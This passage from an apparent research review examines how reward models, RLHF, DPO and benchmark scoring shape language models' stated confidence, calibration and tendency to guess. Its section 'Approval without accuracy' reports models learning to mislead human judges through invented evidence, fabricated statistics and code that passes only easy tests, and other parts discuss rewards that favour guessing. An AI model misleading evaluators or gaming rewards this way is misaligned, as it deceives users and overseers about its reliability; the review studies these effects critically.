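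### Repairing the reward

A stronger test is to change only the reward for confidence and see what happens to the model. Leng and colleagues developed two ways to do this. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model some extra training in which every answer appears with both high and low confidence:

Loss = −log σ(*R*(chosen, high) − *R*(chosen, low)) − log σ(*R*(rejected, low) − *R*(rejected, high))

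The first term rewards high confidence in the answer that raters chose, and the second rewards low confidence in the one they rejected. PPO then uses the corrected reward model as usual.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores during training. It removes the confidence line from the answer, obtains a score *R* for the rest, and compares this with a running average *A* of recent scores. With the stated confidence *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward becomes:

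Adjusted reward = *R* + 2(*R* − *A*)(*s* − 0.5)

If an answer scores one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. For an answer one point below average, the effects are reversed.

Both methods use raters' choices or reward scores in place of labels for correctness, so any mistakes in those choices or scores carry over into training. PPO-C also compares the scores of answers to different prompts with a single average. If a type of question tends to score low, even a correct answer to it would get a higher reward for expressing low confidence.

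The researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence. The figures below are simple averages of their results for Llama3-8B on six test sets, where the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO, no requests for confidence | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
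| PPO, with requests for confidence | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The clearest comparison is between PPO-M and ordinary PPO with the same prompts asking for confidence. They differed only in whether the reward model had been repaired. The repair lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.46 to 0.37, while accuracy hardly changed. For Mistral-7B, the error fell from 0.41 to 0.33. So how the reward model scored stated confidence influenced how much confidence the trained model stated.

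Training with the uncorrected reward could push stated confidence to its limit. Llama3-8B, trained by ordinary PPO with prompts that asked for its confidence, answered 10.5% of GSM8K maths problems correctly, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A model with the same accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC if it rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on every question.

However, the results for PPO without requests for confidence support the claim much less well. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B the calibration error fell on four of the six test sets. For Mistral-7B it rose on five of the six, by less than 0.02 each time. One reason may be that confidence had little room to rise. Before any reward model was involved, the fine-tuned Llama3-8B was already stating almost full confidence on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 12.2% and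 its ECE 0.861.

The repairs helped less than the fall in ECE suggests, because the models had mostly just become less confident overall. AUROC stayed close to 0.5, the level of chance, so the models' confidence was still a very poor guide to which answers were right. On GSM8K without written reasoning, ECE was still 0.80 even with PPO-C.

Raising the strength of the PPO-C correction (the value in the formula above) from 0.5 to 2 reduced ECE on a test of common-sense questions from 0.155 to 0.046. But it also slightly lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 14.7 to 13.7.

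Leng and colleagues also added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss. For Mistral-7B, this cut ECE on the common-sense questions from 0.177 to 0.051, with nearly the same accuracy. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data lowered it to 0.116, so only about half of the improvement came from the new terms.

The biggest limit of these experiments is their use of a confidence tag. The researchers point out that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor answers that give one, so an assistant trained on such data cannot earn a reward by writing "Confidence: 10". The bias also weakened when the researchers removed the instruction that explained the scale. The experiments show that rewarding displayed confidence can make a model overconfident, but not how much of the overconfidence in everyday assistants comes from such rewards.

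### Reward models in 2026

Hedged sentences are closer to what assistants write. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on questions about maths, common sense and general knowledge. One model led RewardBench 2, a current ranking of reward models, and another was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is ...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...").

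An ideal reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Unlike Zhou's test, this one used complete answers, so a missing city name can't explain the penalty for hedging.

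Fein and colleagues then repeated the experiment with confidence tags, using "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. They measured whether the tag that a reward model scored highest went along with its ability to pick the right answer. A correlation of 0 means that the preferred tag carries no information about this. They also tried a repair. They took the difference between the reward model's average internal activations for texts with and without a given feature, which gives a direction **p**, and then removed some or all of that direction from the activation **h** before the final score:

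**h**′ = **h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**

With α = 1 the whole component is gone, and with α = 0.5 half of it is.

| Reward model | No repair | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B (leader) | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

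The OpenAssistant model's preference for a confidence tag was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. In the better models, the preference depended partly on correctness, and for two of them the full repair removed much of the information about correctness. Current reward models favour confidence too much, but in the stronger ones the preference is partly justified.

The penalty for hedged wording was easier to remove. After the repair, the reward models scored hedges on wrong answers more favourably, but still scored direct answers higher on questions where they ranked the options correctly. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty had not been helping them identify good answers, at least on that test.

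Fein and colleagues didn't train any assistants with these reward models, so they can't say how much of the bias would carry over to an assistant. They also tested only one hedging phrase, on questions with known answers, where a hedge adds little. Raters and reward models may well score hedged answers differently on medical or legal questions.

Outsiders can't run the reward models behind proprietary assistants. Those models may have the same bias, or their developers may have corrected it. Older reward models also favoured long answers. Developers then curated the training data to prevent this, and Fein and colleagues found that several newer models now penalise long answers instead. Developers could probably stop reward models from penalising hedges too, but they might also overcorrect.

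### AI judges in place of human raters

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers because they cost less than people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. The researchers added certainty words or hedges to 2,000 answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, without changing the content. The judges could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether each answer matched it. The Llama 3 judges gave these results for answers that GPT-4 had written.

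| Wording of the answer | Right answers accepted (8B judge) | Wrong answers accepted (8B judge) | Right answers accepted (70B judge) | Wrong answers accepted (70B judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% | 94.8% | 32.1% |
| Emphatic | 90.1% | 38.4% | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| Hedged | 47.8% | 12.8% | 91.8% | 23.8% |

The smaller judge rejected more than half of the right answers when they contained a hedge, even though it was given the correct answer. Some of the added hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and the judge may have treated these as refusals. The larger judge's verdicts changed much less. Most of the judges favoured plain wording most, then emphatic wording, then hedged wording, the same order that Zhou and colleagues found in their reward model.

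Judges also chose between two answers to the same request. Adding hedges to a stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the judges' preferences to those of a weaker model. A developer who used these verdicts as preference data would train an assistant to avoid hedges and, in some cases, to give worse answers.

Human judges in the same study judged answers by correctness and showed no such bias. This seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers trusted assertive answers too much. The tasks probably explain the difference. People who only have to decide which answer is correct, on questions where that is clear, have little reason to go by tone. Hosking's crowdworkers had to find errors in longer texts, where checking takes effort. Most of the model judges were weaker than current models, and the bias shrank as models got larger, so today's best judges may penalise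 hedges less.

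## What preference training does to confidence and to accuracy

A reward model that gives hedged answers low scores affects users only if a developer trains an assistant on those scores. How much the assistant then changes depends on the training objective, which also explains how confidence can grow even when nobody has rewarded a confident tone.

### Matching the data and maximising the reward

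The penalty in next-word training, −log *p*, pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Reward training has no such target. Suppose answer A has an average reward of 0.6 and answer B has 0.4. A model that gives A with probability *q* and B otherwise has an expected reward of 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This is highest when *q* is 1, so if nothing else constrains the model, training pushes it towards always giving A, even if A's advantage is small.

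*Know When You're Wrong* expresses the difference through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Lowering the next-word penalty also lowers the divergence between the data's probabilities and the model's. But the resulting confidence is only as accurate as the data. If nine pages in ten repeat a popular myth, a model that fits them perfectly gives the myth a probability of 90%.

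Base models seem to be well calibrated after pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* groups answers by meaning, so that two phrasings of the same answer count as one, and reports good calibration even for base models with a billion parameters or fewer. It argues that calibration depends on whether the model can predict how likely each meaning is before it starts to write. It also reports that reasoning step by step before answering can break calibration, so reward training isn't the only possible cause of poor calibration.

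### How far a reward moves a model

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For any prompt, the probabilities that maximise this objective are:

New probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / *Z*

*Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when we compare two answers:

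New odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap/β)

With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The consequences depend on what the two answers are.

| Two possible replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A or answer B | 60% / 40% | 92% / 8% |
| The same answer, plain or hedged | 50% / 50% | 88% / 12% |

In the first row, the model puts more of its probability on one answer. In the second, it gives the same answer as often as before, and only its wording changes. A researcher who measures the answer's probability would detect only the first change. A user would notice the new wording but might never see the shift in probability.

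A smaller β makes both changes larger. A reward gap of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. A model that started at 50% would give that reply 73% of the time with β = 1, matching the raters, and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. Raters' mild preference for plain over hedged text would justify a gap of only about 0.18, but that would still raise the share of plain wording from 50% to 59% at β = 0.5, and to 86% at β = 0.1.

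Whether concentrating on one answer makes a model more accurate or just more certain depends on what the training rewards. For example, on a set of questions with two possible answers, a calibrated model might give its top answer a probability of 60% and find that answer correct 60% of the time. If training always rewards the top answer, perhaps because it reads more smoothly, and raises its probability to 92%, the model becomes 32 points overconfident, because that answer is still right only 60% of the time. If the model picks answers according to these probabilities, its accuracy still rises slightly, from 52% to 58%, because it gives its top answer more often.

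If the reward instead always goes to the right answer, right answers that started at 60% probability rise to 92%, and those that started at 40% rise to 83%. The model's top answer is then always right, but its confidence is only 92% or 83%, which is too low. The same formula therefore produces underconfidence here and overconfidence in the previous case. On questions outside its training, the model improves this way only to the extent that it has learned what makes an answer right.

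These are the best solutions for the objective, and real training may stop well short of them. But they show how a reward that doesn't depend on wording can still push the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1.

### The DPO loss

DPO comes from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives β × log(new probability/starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If we put this in place of the score in the reward model's loss, the constant cancels and the separate reward model is no longer necessary:

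Loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. Before training the two are equal, so the loss is 0.69. In the example above, the chosen answer's probability rose from 60% to 92%, and the rejected answer's fell from 40% to 8%. The logs of the two ratios π/π₀ are about 0.42 and −1.58, which differ by 2. Multiplying by β = 0.5 gives 1, so the loss is 0.31.

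If raters pick the first answer in 73% of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' scores corresponds to a 73% preference for the first. A wider gap would add more loss in the 27% of cases that go the other way than it would remove in the rest. If the same answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the model can approach certainty for as long as training continues.

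The loss also depends only on how the two ratios compare. If the chosen answer *falls* from 60% to 30% while the rejected one falls from 40% to 2.7%, the loss is again 0.31, though the model now gives two thirds of its probability to other replies that nobody compared. *Know When You're Wrong* makes the general point that DPO fits the probability that one answer beats another, and that its loss does not tie an answer's own probability to how often that answer is right.

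### Three ways of training Qwen3-4B

The theory predicts that SFT should calibrate a model, while reinforcement learning and DPO should push its confidence to extremes. The best-known measurement that fits this prediction is an old one, from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which found the model less well calibrated after post-training than before. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) cites the report as a case of RLHF "ruining calibration". But comparing a model before and after all of post-training can't isolate the effect of human ratings.

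Models from that period also differed in how much calibration they lost. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence, although OpenAI had trained both models with human feedback.

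*Know When You're Wrong* ran a more controlled test. Researchers at Amazon trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples for 1,600 steps each, using SFT for one, DPO for another and GRPO for the third. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt, and here the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The results are averages over seven tests.

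| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Relative to the starting model, GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE and raised accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The paper's summary says that both methods degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, which is true relative to SFT but mostly not relative to the starting model. The starting model had already gone through GRPO at Alibaba, so the experiment mainly shows that SFT can repair calibration. It doesn't show how much damage the first round of reward training did.

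The researchers attribute the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to better accuracy. This explanation can be checked against the averages below, which come from their results for ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

| Model | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78% | 98% | 54% | 72% |
| After SFT | 84% | 84% | 53% | 54% |
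| After GRPO | 80% | 99% | 54% | 50% |
| After DPO | 82% | 99% | 53% | 53% |

The explanation fits the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where confidence stayed near 100% and accuracy rose slightly. It doesn't fit those on TriviaQA, where accuracy barely changed but average confidence fell by about 20 points and was slightly too low after GRPO. This is probably because the training examples included wrong answers for the model to assess, so GRPO and DPO both rewarded "No" when it was correct.

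After DPO, average confidence on TriviaQA matched accuracy, but expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.172. The model had almost no confidence in the four groups of answers it rated lowest, although 14% to 27% of those answers were right. It had full confidence in another group that was right only 62% of the time. A reward that multiplies the odds should have this effect, because it pushes confidence toward both ends of the scale rather than raising it across the board.

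Confidence like this is hard to act on. Raising the confidence threshold for looking up documents from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookups only from 25% of questions to 31%. The same change increased the SFT model's lookups from under 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to set how cautious the system should be.

The DPO pairs were built without human preferences, by matching each training answer with a wrong label or an empty string. The training answer was therefore always preferred, and in that case the DPO loss can keep falling indefinitely. β was also only 0.05. Pairs based on real human choices would contain more disagreement and might sharpen the model less.

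SFT also succeeded partly because the researchers trained and tested on the same seven benchmarks, which made the training data representative of the test. An assistant's general fine-tuning data can't represent every question users will ask. This may be why near-certain wrong answers already increased at the SFT stage of Tülu 3, in the checkpoint results from *The Alignment Paradox*.

The paper attributes poor calibration to reinforcement learning and says that nearly all modern models finish their training with it. But calibration varies widely among the finished models in its own results. On four classification tasks, GLM4-9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086, while Gemma3-4B had one between 0.154 and 0.357. If both models finished with reinforcement learning, the data, the reward or the length of training must also matter a good deal.

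### Results that go the other way

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. In its calibration test, the models sorted 500 voice-assistant commands into 60 categories such as "alarm query". Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the text it produced. The study includes eight pairs of a base model and the assistant ("instruct" model) built from it.

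| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruct | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 | 23.4% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.157 | 0.179 | 15.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.380 | 0.448 | 60.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 | 68.8% | 64.2% |
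| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 | 65.0% | 62.2% |

Calibration got worse in five pairs and better in three, with big improvements for the two larger Qwen models. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that post-training has no consistent effect on calibration. That conclusion is fair for this test, and the results show that turning a base model into an assistant doesn't always harm calibration.

The table is weaker evidence about overconfidence, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 68.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.396. Overconfidence alone can't explain that, since even 100% confidence in every answer would give an ECE of only 0.312. The base model must have been underconfident on some commands, so post-training could have improved its ECE by making it more confident.

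A base model may look underconfident here because it spreads its probability over many ways of continuing the text, which lowers the probability of any particular label. An assistant that has learned to reply with the label alone would appear more confident even if the labels' probabilities relative to each other stayed the same.

The Brier score is also less favourable than ECE, worsening in six of the eight pairs. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell by more than half, but its accuracy dropped by 7 points and its Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.160. The accuracy gain reported for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper the model scores 46.9% on the same test, which would turn the gain into a small loss.

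Results are similarly mixed for models that take images as well as text. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared LLaVA and Qwen-VL models before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, so the effect on calibration depended on which rose faster. Calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

All these results use probabilities that users don't see. On stated confidence, *Know When You're Wrong* cites *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) as showing that RLHF causes overconfidence. But *Just Ask for Calibration* also reports that the confidence preference-trained models state when asked is generally better calibrated than their token probabilities. So preference training can distort the probabilities while leaving the model with usable information about its own reliability.

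That finding was about assistants from 2023 and doesn't hold everywhere. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit of small open-weight models, stated confidence was far worse calibrated than token probabilities on the hard MMLU-Pro exam, though often no worse on easier tests. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, the reward for a confidence score changed how much confidence a model stated, which suggests that the details of training also matter.

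### Approval without accuracy

If preference training teaches models to sound confident rather than to be competent, their answers should become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, although a later review disputes it.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. The researchers trained both models with PPO and asked people to judge output from before and after the training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced the output.

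For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on this kind of argument, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The last two columns count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
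| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The researchers also looked at why the wrong answers had become more convincing. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more relevant and the arguments had fewer contradictions. In one case it made up statistics, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read and had fewer obvious errors. None of these changes is confident wording in the narrow sense, so an assistant can become more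 persuasive while hedging as much as before.

The reward in the programming task came from tests rather than human preferences. It was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for a problem and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their judges tended to write a few simple tests, and it correlated better with the judges' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49). But a program that passes two easy tests and fails the rest gets the full reward, so training on it encourages such programs. The reading task has a different weakness, which is that the judges could barely check the answers. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

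Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the original code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures in the table therefore can't be taken as a measure of what ordinary RLHF does. However, they didn't rerun the other experiments, and one failed replication doesn't show that RLHF never makes wrong answers more convincing.

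### Wrong answers in place of no answer

The study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues uses far more data. It covers 32 models from 2020 to 2023, in OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical text editing, each with 15 phrasings. A program sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant replies included refusals and any other output that wasn't an answer.

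Assistants gave more correct answers than base models, but also more wrong ones, because avoidance dropped sharply and had almost disappeared in GPT-4. Wrong answers as a share of wrong and avoidant answers combined, essentially the hallucination rate described earlier, were much higher for assistants. Avoidance also did not reliably increase with difficulty, so users could not expect the models to stop guessing at any level of difficulty.

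This is a change for the worse in displayed confidence, because a plausible wrong answer is more likely to mislead someone than garbled text is. In a separate test, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They checked reliably only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where anyone can verify the result.

However, much of the base models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than admissions of ignorance. Such admissions made up a larger share of avoidance in the assistants, though not consistently, and not by enough to offset the overall fall in avoidance. Suppose a base model answers 20 questions in 100 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and produces nonsense for the other 50. Its assistant answers 50 correctly and 45 incorrectly, and declines 5. The hallucination rate rises from 38% (30 of 80) to 90% (45 of 50), but the assistant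 also gives 30 more correct answers, either because it knows more or because it is better at expressing what it knows.

The BLOOM results are also evidence that human preferences are not the only cause of the shift from avoidance to wrong answers. BigScience fine-tuned the assistant versions on many tasks without any preference training, and these models showed the same shift. Teaching a model to respond to every request in the expected format seems to be enough to cause it. The shift was less pronounced in the LLaMA 2 chat models, which did have RLHF.

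These models are now at least three years old, and the study left out systems that use tools or extended reasoning. Newer models don't necessarily show the same shift. As noted earlier, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions.

### Whether accuracy improves at the same stage

The cleanest way to test the replacement claim is to compare accuracy immediately before and after preference training. In the results given earlier, Tülu 3.1-8B gained about 16 points on GSM8K and 3 on MMLU at that stage, and Llama3-8B gained between 2 and 3 points from ordinary PPO. DPO also raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy by 3 points, though its preference pairs were built from right and wrong answers.

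Gains this small can come partly from concentration, as in the worked example where accuracy rose from 52% to 58% without any new knowledge. The 16-point gain on GSM8K is harder to explain that way. In either case the user gets more right answers, so confidence hasn't replaced competence, even if it has grown faster.

Performance can still get worse on individual tasks. In Ganesh and colleagues' voice-command test, the assistant versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B were less accurate and less well calibrated than their base models, as the replacement claim predicts. But both assistants beat their base models on the study's overall score, which covers all eight datasets, by about 2 points for Llama and nearly 10 for Mistral.

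## Why rewarding correct answers also teaches guessing

BigScience's BLOOM assistants gave more wrong answers and fewer non-answers than their base models, although their training used no human preferences. One explanation is that any test or reward that counts only right answers favours guessing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 points on average. Even with a 1% chance, guessing would score higher on average than declining. Training that raises this score will therefore favour answering over declining, even if nobody involved prefers confident wording.

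*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that rewarding correct answers also teaches models to guess. An earlier version, which OpenAI released in September 2025, sets out the mathematics and explains why pretraining produces wrong answers and why post-training often fails to replace them with "I don't know".

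### Errors that begin in pretraining

The OpenAI paper assumes a training text without a single error and shows that a model trained on it would still write false statements. The proof compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Take a list in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. A model can sort this list by marking a statement as valid if its probability of writing that statement is above a certain threshold. The paper proves that:

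Error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − δ

*V* is the number of valid replies to a question and *E* is the number of false ones. For a birthday, *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *E* is 364, so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the threshold, and ordinary next-word training tends to make it small.

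If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no pattern reveals it. The model can then sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance, with an error rate of 50%. If a fifth of birthday questions concern such people, those questions alone add 10 percentage points to the overall sorting error, so the model must get roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how common such questions are. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The full theorem also subtracts a margin for chance, which is large for small samples. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about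 18%.

The theorem covers errors about arbitrary facts, not errors that a better model could avoid. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and counted one.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper defines errors as plausible falsehoods, but to do so it assumes that the training text is error-free. Real training text contains mistakes, which would add to the error rate.

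This explains why base models give wrong answers, but not why they would be overconfident. A base model that assigns each possible birthday a probability of 1 in 365 is perfectly calibrated. But when it has to answer, it picks one date and states it in the same flat style as its training text, so a reader sees none of the uncertainty. The same pattern can appear in finished assistants. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates.

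The theorem does not make such errors inevitable either. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes them. The bound does not apply to this program because it assumes δ is small, and the program declines far more often than the training text does. In principle, post-training could move a model in this direction.

### What benchmarks reward

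According to the OpenAI paper, post-training often fails to do this because developers judge models mainly by tests that give no credit for declining to answer. The researchers checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards or developers' reports, including MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. An admission of ignorance may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. The survey dates from June 2025. Some tests, such as Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience, do deduct points for wrong answers.

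Benchmarks usually affect a model only indirectly, because developers use them to choose between versions and training methods. If one version declines to answer when it is unsure and an otherwise identical one guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score. The paper doesn't measure how often benchmark scores decide which model a company releases, and it contains no experiment in which changing the grading changed a model. The effect is much more direct in RLVR, where training uses the grade to adjust the model's parameters.

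Right-or-wrong grading gives an answer the same score however it is worded, so the argument explains why a model would guess instead of declining to answer, but not why it would word the guess emphatically or state 100% confidence.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The OpenAI researchers propose changing existing benchmarks so that each question states a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

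*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a 20% chance of being right and a threshold of 0.75, a guess scores an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, compared with 0.2 points under plain grading.

Some school exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The researchers want the instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adapt to it. One model could then be the best at every threshold. Testers could also check whether the model declines to answer more often as the threshold rises, without asking it to give its confidence as a number.

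The SimpleQA results given earlier for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini show how much the scoring rule can matter. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by 2 percentage points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. When it answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

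OpenAI doesn't isolate what caused the difference, and the two models differ in many ways. But both are reasoning models, so training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it guess. OpenAI's earlier *Introducing SimpleQA* supports this, reporting that o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, declined questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

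Another option is to keep rewarding right answers but make the reward depend on stated confidence too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

Reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

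The second term is the Brier penalty. For the earlier answer with a 20% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 100% gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, which averages −0.6. A stated confidence of 20% gives 0.36 or −0.04, which averages 0.04. The ordinary reward would average 0.2 in both cases.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model does best by stating a confidence of *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every penalty that rewards accurate confidence has this second effect. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right, rated at 20%, would earn about −0.3 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, rated at 0%, would earn 0, so a model could gain by giving answers that it can be sure are wrong.

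RLCR doesn't reward declining to answer. If the model states its low confidence, a guess with a 20% chance of being right still earns slightly more on average than an "I don't know" worth 0 points. The method therefore targets the confidence stated with an answer rather than the decision to answer.

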